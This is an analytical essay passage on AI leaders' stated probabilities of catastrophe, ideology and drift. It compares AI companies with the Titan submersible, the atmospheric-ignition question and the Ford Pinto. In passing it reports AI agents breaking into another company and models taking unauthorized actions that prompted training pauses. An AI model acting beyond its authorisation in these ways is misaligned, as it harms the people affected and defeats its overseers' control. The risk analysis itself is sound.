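| Machine learning researchers, 2022 | Extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI advances | 5% | Not given |
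| The same survey, different question | Such an outcome from losing control of advanced AI | 10% | Not given |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Audience at a Harvard event, before it began | Nearly the same as in 2023 | 40–60% | 50.5% |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from any cause, with AI contributing about 3 points | Not given | 5% |

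The mean in 2023 was much higher than the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. For example, if 80 percent of researchers had answered 5 percent and the rest had answered 61 percent, the median would be 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. Amodei's 25 percent is well above the survey's median but not far from its mean.

Answers also depend heavily on wording. In 2022, the median estimate was twice as high for extinction through losing control of AI as for extinction from AI by any route, even though the second includes the first and so must be at least as likely. The Harvard result shows how much answers depend on who attends, though that audience also answered more than two years later and got a slightly different question.

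These surveys are old by the standards of the field. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions another round in 2024 but describes the results as "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10% (2026)*, a paper from November 2026, still used the 2023 figures as its human benchmark. The surveyed researchers answered before AI agents broke into another company or proved famous conjectures, and their views may have changed since.

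A survey of published researchers may not show what lab staff believe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with basic AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This would fit Coxon's contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic if Anthropic's staff know those ideas better than OpenAI's do. The result could also be because people who are already worried read more about safety.

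There seems to be no published survey of a representative sample of employees at the frontier companies. *Pacing the Frontier* is a poor substitute because people could sign it without thinking catastrophe was likely. An anonymous survey would be cheap to run, but it would need questions about more than p(doom) to distinguish knowing acceptance of risk from slipping standards. For instance, researchers could ask respondents whether they had seen a safety check become shorter over the past year, and whether anyone had given a reason.

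Public opinion surveys usually omit the question that matters for consent, which is how much risk people would accept and for what benefit. The questionnaire in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) covers how likely people think AI is to cause extinction in the next decade or two, and whether they think society should speed up, carry on, slow down or pause. An answer of "5 percent" and "slow down" doesn't show whether the respondent would accept a 1 percent risk, or a 5 percent risk in exchange for a cure for cancer.

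*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a report by the Institute for Security and Technology, comes closer. In its survey, 61 percent of respondents put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the level at which they would push for action. The survey rightly compares the risk with each respondent's own limit, but it was about AI and national security, and its respondents can't represent the public whose consent Häggström wants.

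### Telling ideology from conviction

Many critics think that the people building AI are driven by an ideology. This is hard to test unless "ideology" means something other than a belief the critic dislikes. An ideology belongs to a group, forms part of its members' identity, and survives evidence against it, whereas a conviction is a reasoned judgment that a person could hold alone and would drop if the reasons failed. Plenty of harmless organizations have a shared mission that their staff identify with, so the main test is whether people change their minds in response to evidence.

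Effective accelerationism, a movement that formed online in 2022, is the most obvious candidate. Its followers want people to develop technology, especially AI, as fast as possible. The investor Marc Andreessen expressed a similar view in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, where he wrote that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. Someone who thinks this way will treat a call for caution as a threat to human life. But this view does not fit the executives who publicly say the risks are large very well, because Amodei, Altman and Pachocki have all called for ways to slow down.

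Another candidate is the belief that machines would be acceptable successors to humanity. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells a reported argument between Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page. Page expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources and the best to win. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", someone who favors humans over digital forms of life. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone, since humans succeeded earlier forms of life.

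People who hold the successor view, that AI should replace humanity, don't see extinction as entirely bad, so a high p(doom) gives them no reason to stop. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that some people in the industry want this replacement, according to the record on openparliament.ca. He also cited the desire to make a lot of money and the belief that somebody else will build AI anyway. Some people do hold the successor view, but none of the executives who gave a probability of catastrophe has used it to defend going ahead. Musk says he fell out with Page over it, and he then founded an AI company anyway.

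In their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the broader claim that a set of overlapping movements drives the pursuit of human-level AI. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, movements concerned with transforming humanity or with its very long-term future. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle back to twentieth-century eugenics. They think developers should build systems with a defined purpose, which engineers can test, and stop trying to build one that can do everything.

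Belief explains why DeepMind's founders started in 2010, which competition cannot, because there was hardly a race to join. They needed some reason to think that human-level AI was possible and worth a career. Belief also explains why worried people so often found another AI company, since they share the view that whoever builds the technology will decide the future.

The same bundle also includes the builders' fiercest opponents. Yudkowsky helped found the rationalist movement, yet he wants to stop the development of superintelligence. He and Soares agree with Page and Sutton that never building machines smarter than humans would be a tragedy. People with nearly the same hopes for the distant future can reach opposite conclusions about what to do now, so those hopes alone can't explain why the companies keep building.

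In *Empire of AI*, her 2025 book about OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao describes camps of "boomers" and "doomers" whose faith in the coming technology is almost religious. She also reports that at a company retreat, Sutskever burned a wooden effigy representing a misaligned AI. Rituals like this suggest that belief in superintelligence was part of how people at OpenAI saw themselves, but they don't show that the belief was immune to evidence. A group with strange customs can still be right, and AI has since advanced much as the believers expected.

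Leaders with opposed philosophies also behave alike. Amodei thinks there is a one in four chance of disaster, Musk is resigned to whatever happens, and Huang compared AI to a microwave oven, yet all of them kept supplying or building it. If philosophy makes so little difference to their conduct, something they share probably explains more of it, such as the rivals and investors they all face. A defender of the ideological explanation could answer that they also share an assumption that AI progress is inevitable, but someone could come to believe that by watching competitors, so the shared assumption doesn't show whether ideology came first.

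Anthropic's belief that no rival will act responsibly is a more interesting test of ideology, because it is shared and central to the company's purpose. Coxon told Axios that there is sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helps people justify pushing ahead. If the belief were ideological, it should have survived OpenAI's August pause unchanged. Anthropic at first said it had no need to pause, but Nolan reports that by September both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorized actions. Amodei later published proposals for pacing development together. The belief seems to respond to evidence, though perhaps slowly.

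Nolan also reports that both companies hope more powerful AI will work out how to make later AI safe. This hope could become ideological if the companies treated every new danger as a reason to build a stronger system to deal with it, since no danger could then be a reason to stop. It would remain a reasoned conviction if they said in advance which alignment problems they expect their next models to solve, and slowed down when the models failed.

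### Yudkowsky and Soares on why the builders continue

Yudkowsky and Soares have known many of the founders of these companies, and they don't think one motive explains all of them. They accept that competition is part of the explanation. An engineer at OpenAI may reason that Google would destroy the world even if OpenAI closed, and that a large salary is pleasant in the meantime. Musk said in June 2025 that AI was happening with or without him, so he could be "either a spectator or a participant". But Yudkowsky and Soares think this sort of reasoning is overrated as an explanation, and they put more weight on ordinary human failings.

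One of these is getting used to extreme risk. Structural engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that a bridge will fail seriously over fifty years. A 10 percent risk is ten thousand times higher, and AI researchers discuss such figures casually. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to anesthesiologists, whose patients died at a rate of 1 to 10 in 10,000 for more than two decades from the 1950s. The profession studied its death rate extensively but found it good by the standards of medicine and let it stay at more than a hundred times today's level. This is a useful addition to the drift models because people knew the rate and stopped regarding it as something to reduce, without any migration taking place.

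They also blame the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how hard a project will be. When a contractor who has never built a bridge puts the chance of problems at 20 percent, that figure is more likely a polite way of admitting some risk than a real estimate. Founders are selected for optimism, much as the unilateralist's curse predicts, and Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the people who fully understood the danger never started AI companies.

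Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that some leaders don't believe their own warnings. What people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they expect to happen can all differ. They think Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably end the world but create great companies along the way has a "missing mood", because someone who pictured the death of every person they knew wouldn't add a joke about business. In 2015, calling AI a threat to the world could also attract funding and make a person seem visionary. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it may be less puzzling that leaders accept such risks, because the probabilities they stated were never beliefs that could guide their conduct.

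Coxon, by contrast, says that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express fear in private, so their public statements would understate what they feel. Both accounts may be accurate, since Yudkowsky and Soares were writing mainly about 2015, and ten years of progress could have turned an exciting story into a real fear. Private fear doesn't prove deep belief either. A costly act, such as giving up unvested shares or delaying a profitable model, would be better evidence, and by that standard Coxon's belief is easier to verify than that of most executives.

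Yudkowsky and Soares call much of this a guess, and their guess depends on their view of the risk. They are convinced that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, so they need to explain why intelligent people would build something that would kill them. Someone who thinks 25 percent is a reasonable estimate has less to explain, because the marginal-risk argument could lead a thoughtful executive to go ahead at those odds.

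## Earlier cases in which leaders knew of a danger and went ahead

It is hard to find out what a company's leaders believe about a danger while the company is still running. With older cases, investigators and historians have had time to read the documents, and the outcome is known. Three such cases are the submersible *Titan*, the Manhattan Project's question of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s notorious for fuel-tank fires. The same five questions apply to each. Did the people in charge say there was a danger? Did they have a threshold for stopping? Who bore the risk? Who could refuse it? Did safety practices weaken after they went ahead?

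These three cases show in detail what conviction, calculation and drift look like, and how easily people can mistake one for another. But three hand-picked cases can't show how often leaders who know of a danger go ahead, or how often disaster follows, especially when two are famous because people died and the third because of what was at stake.

### Conviction at the top of OceanGate

OceanGate, an American company with about 30 staff, took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,840 meters down. Builders of deep-diving submersibles typically use steel or titanium, but the main part of the hull of OceanGate's *Titan* was carbon fiber, which is lighter. On 18 June 2023 the hull imploded, killing all five people aboard, including the pilot, Stockton Rush, who was OceanGate's co-founder and chief executive.

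Rush was proud of breaking rules. "I've broken some rules to make this," he said of the *Titan* in 2021, according to *OceanGate Titan*, an article by the safety consultancy Aerossurance that reproduces parts of the US Coast Guard's investigation. The next year he told a conference that people who weren't breaking things weren't innovating. He thought classification societies held innovation back, and he never had the *Titan* certified.

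Rush received plenty of warnings. In January 2018 his director of marine operations, David Lochridge, reported "very visible signs of delamination and porosity" (separating layers and small holes) in offcuts from the first hull. At a recorded meeting soon afterwards, Rush said he wouldn't force anyone to join his "religion". OceanGate fired Lochridge four days later, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025). Dozens of people in the industry then signed a letter urging Rush to follow the classification rules. The Marine Technology Society never formally sent it, but Rush got a copy and told one of the signatories that certification was "too expensive" and "not doable".

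Rush wasn't completely closed to evidence, although the word "religion" suggests an ideology. He could apparently accept bad news about the hull while getting rid of the people who reported it. In 2019 people aboard the *Titan* heard cracking on several test dives, and an employee then found a crack in the hull. The director of engineering called the hull "done" and refused to approve that summer's expedition. He soon lost his job too, but OceanGate cancelled the expedition and, after more tests, scrapped the hull.

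Unlike the AI executives, Rush didn't tell the public that his product might kill people. The US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) concludes that he made sustained efforts to misrepresent the *Titan* as indestructible.

### Drift in OceanGate's daily work

One scale model of the second hull imploded at a simulated depth of 2,800 meters, and OceanGate stopped the test of another at 2,500 meters because it was about to fail. The company blamed wrinkles in the carbon fiber and changed how it bonded the layers, but it never tested a model made in the new way. The finished hull survived a simulated 4,200 meters in a test tank. OceanGate therefore knew that the hull could reach the *Titanic*, but not how many times it could do so. After 11 more test dives, none deeper than 170 meters, it began the expeditions.

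To tell when the hull was wearing out, OceanGate relied on sensors that picked up the sound of tiny cracks forming. After 30 such sounds in one dive, the pilot would see a yellow warning, and after 50, a red one that required him to abort the dive. OceanGate had set this threshold in advance, but had based it on hulls made by other methods. The count also reset before each dive and excluded sounds at the surface. The Jerusalem Post reports that Rush chose all the alert thresholds and was completely opposed to an audible alarm.

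On 15 July 2022 the *Titan* was coming up from what OceanGate called dive 80, a count that included 49 dives by the scrapped hull. The people inside and the crew of a small boat on the surface heard a loud bang. Customers and staff learned that the hull had shifted in its metal cradle. Rush looked at the sensor data and told the director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." On the next two dives the *Titan* reached the *Titanic* and returned safely, much like the lucky escapes in the near-miss experiments.

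The bang was probably the sound of layers separating. OceanGate's staff had plotted the strain on the hull against the time of day, which made it hard to compare one dive with another. Federal investigators plotted the same data against depth and saw that the hull had responded differently near the surface on every dive after the bang. The warning system never gave an alert. When a contractor passed on customers' worries about the noise, an OceanGate director told her, "You have a bad attitude, you don't have an explorer mindset," and the company sent her home early.

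OceanGate had neglected other precautions. To save time, Rush had the 3,500-pound front dome fastened with only four of its 18 bolts. In June 2021 the four bolts sheared with customers inside, and the dome fell off. Nobody was hurt, and OceanGate went back to using all 18. Its safety manual said that three "strikes" should cancel a dive, but the Coast Guard couldn't find any dive cancelled under this rule. After the 2022 season OceanGate left the *Titan* uncovered in a parking lot in Newfoundland. The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight* attributes this to mounting financial pressure. The following spring the company towed the *Titan* behind its support ship for about 2,900 nautical miles, whereas earlier expeditions had carried it on deck. Nobody had studied how frost or towing would affect the hull.

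Most of these shortcuts saved time or money and did no visible harm that day, as Rasmussen would expect. He mainly describes work moving toward the boundary of acceptable performance, but at OceanGate the boundary also moved closer, because the hull got weaker while the target depth stayed the same. The hull had survived pressure equivalent to 4,200 meters in a test tank, but it failed at about 3,350 meters. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* finds that damage probably built up with each dive.

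Investigators disagree somewhat about how much OceanGate knew. The National Transportation Safety Board found the company "unaware" that the hull was damaged after dive 80. The Coast Guard stressed that OceanGate took no action on the data it had, as The Washington Times (2025) reported, and concluded that Rush's negligence contributed to four deaths. The two agencies can both be right. Rush didn't know the hull was failing, but his certainty made the drift harder to see, and he had rejected outside certification and lost or fired several of the people most likely to tell him.

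He was also in an unusual position, because he created the pressure as chief executive and then gave in to it as the pilot.

### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air

Early in the Manhattan Project, physicists asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, a leading theorist on the project, dismissed the idea at once, but Arthur Compton, another senior physicist, took it more seriously. Compton later recalled thinking it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

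In August 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in a technical report. A fusion reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. The energy comes from nitrogen nuclei fusing, and the main loss is through radiation from hot electrons, which escapes because air is so transparent to it. Where the physicists didn't know a quantity, they deliberately chose values that made the reaction more likely to spread, assuming, for instance, that nuclei react whenever they collide. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature.

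They measured this margin by the ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor. At a factor of 1, the air could just keep burning. They found it disquieting that the margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could heat enough air to those temperatures. Even in that case, collisions between electrons and light would drain away additional energy, through an effect Compton himself had discovered.

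This was reassuring but not quite final, since the report's last page mentions a "distant possibility" that some less simple kind of burning could sustain itself, and recommends further work. The report also appeared thirteen months after the first test, so it doesn't prove what the physicists had worked out beforehand. Teller had told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because they were then extrapolating further from known facts.

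Bethe remembered no such doubt. In a 1991 interview quoted by Physics Forums user undefined314, he said that Konopinski's work had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* likewise says that physicists knew ignition was impossible by the time Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the test would destroy all life. In 1979, two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory ruled out ignition on Earth under any circumstances.

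### Compton's three in a million

In the usual story, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculations came out just below that.

There are good reasons to doubt this story. It comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton years after the war. Retellings also disagree about what the number represents. In some it is Compton's limit, in others it is the physicists' result, and in one Compton told the project's scientific director, Robert Oppenheimer, that even the slightest chance should end the work. The 1946 report contains a ratio of energies but no probability, and it is unclear how anyone would have turned one into the other. Someone who agreed with Bethe that the danger was zero wouldn't have needed a limit.

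If the limit was real, it was far below the risks discussed in the AI debate. A 10 percent risk is more than 30,000 times the limit, and Amodei's 25 percent is more than 80,000 times, though his figure also covers outcomes short of extinction.

A very small calculated risk can be misleading, however, because the calculation may be wrong. Suppose that one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and that the mistake leaves a 1 percent chance of ignition. This alone adds a risk of one in 100,000, more than three times Compton's limit. The physicists could make a mistake less likely by checking their work, since they understood the main forces involved and could choose pessimistic values for the rest. Nobody knows how to do a similar calculation for superintelligence, so a figure like Amodei's can only be a personal estimate.

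The physicists didn't ask the people they might have killed. In *The Doomsday Machine*, Daniel Ellsberg writes that he found no evidence that they even told the civilian authorities. Before an underwater bomb test in 1946, the physicist Percy Bridgman objected in a letter that, to an outsider, the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak. Military leaders received the letter, but it isn't clear that it changed anything.

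There is little sign that physicists lowered their standards after the first nuclear test on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They returned to the question in 1946 and again in the 1970s, and each time they had better reasons for confidence than the fact that earlier explosions had not ignited it. After the bang on the Titan's dive 80, by contrast, Stockton Rush had little reason for confidence beyond the sub's safe return from the next dive.

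### The Pinto as routine

In the traditional story of the Pinto, which Vaughan also told, Ford weighed lives against the cost of a repair and kept selling the car. The story has become the standard example of the amoral calculator.

Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, examined original documents and interviewed people about the case. They concluded that there was never a "decision" to market an unsafe vehicle, and that the car resulted from the routine work of separate parts of the organization. They faulted earlier writers for concentrating on decision-makers in a single company and neglecting the rest of the industry, the law and the regulators.

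An invented example shows how this could happen. One office at a carmaker places the fuel tank where it leaves the most room for luggage. A second checks that the car meets the weak legal standard for crashes. A third estimates what a stricter standard would cost and puts a value on lives, as such estimates do. None of them has decided to sell a car that catches fire in crashes. But if someone later finds the third office's estimate, it will look like the reason for the other two offices' decisions.

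Ford could still be at fault under Lee and Ermann's reading. People in a company can know about a hazard without anyone deciding to accept it, and a company that divides responsibility finely enough may never have to make the decision. A critic could also hold executives responsible for how they divide the work. But if Lee and Ermann are right, even a document that compares lives with dollars is weak evidence of a knowing choice until someone shows that the people who approved the product used it.

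Their criticism also applies to accounts of OceanGate that blame only Rush. Concentrating on him makes sense because the company had about 30 employees and he piloted the vessel himself, but he also took advantage of weak rules. From 1994 to 2017, 68 percent of new submersibles fell outside the research, tourist and government categories. A representative of the Marine Technology Society told investigators that the industry had learned to "just find an exception". Lochridge complained to the federal workplace safety agency in 2018, but neither its investigator nor the Coast Guard officer responsible for inspections could recall the two agencies communicating about OceanGate. Canada's transport department knew that the *Titan* was operating from St. John's but didn't know that it was unregistered in any country.

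### The three cases and the AI companies

| Question | OceanGate | Atmospheric ignition | Ford Pinto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did leaders state the danger? | Staff and outsiders did; Rush presented the vessel as indestructible | Yes, within the project | Only in internal estimates, in the traditional story |
| Was there a threshold for stopping? | 50 cracking sounds in a dive, or three strikes; neither took the second hull out of service | Three in a million, if Buck's account is right | None known; a cost comparison, in the traditional story |
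| Who bore the risk? | Rush, an expert on the *Titanic* and paying customers | Everyone on Earth | People in the cars |
| Who could refuse it? | Customers, with misleading information; staff, at the cost of their jobs | A few people running the project | Buyers, if they had known |
| Did practice slip afterwards? | Yes, in many small ways | No clear sign on this question | Routine work produced the danger from the start, according to Lee and Ermann |

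AI companies resemble OceanGate most in how they control danger. They choose their own thresholds, judge whether a model has reached one, and can rewrite the rules. OceanGate took its alarm levels from older hulls that failed in a different way, and AI companies could make the same mistake if they design tests around the failures of earlier models. METR doubts that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

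The AI companies, however, are much more open about the danger. OceanGate sued Lochridge after he complained to the government, whereas hundreds of Anthropic and OpenAI employees signed a public call for tools to slow the industry down. A problem is more likely to become known in a company where people can say such things and keep their jobs, though it is less certain that anyone will then act on it.

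AI executives would die along with everyone else in the worst case, but Rush's death is a reason not to find this reassuring. He trusted the *Titan* with his own life, which is good evidence that he was sincere, but his trust didn't make the hull any stronger. Unlike his customers, who could have stayed on the ship, most people can't opt out of the risk from AI.

In that respect AI is closer to the atmospheric question, where a small group of experts racing a dangerous rival decided for everyone. But Compton, by his own account, thought losing to Hitler would be better than risking the end of humanity. Today's executives reason the opposite way. Amodei gives the danger of authoritarian states building powerful AI first as a reason to continue, at far higher odds of catastrophe. He does discuss the risk in public, where voters and courts can object, while the physicists kept theirs secret.

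The Pinto case is a warning to whoever investigates the first AI disaster not to rely on quotations, which will be easy to find. Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world and the great companies along the way could easily become as famous as Ford's price for a life, and it would seem to explain the disaster. The investigator would still need to find out who approved the particular model, which test results they had seen, and whether anyone mentioned the risk when the decision was made.
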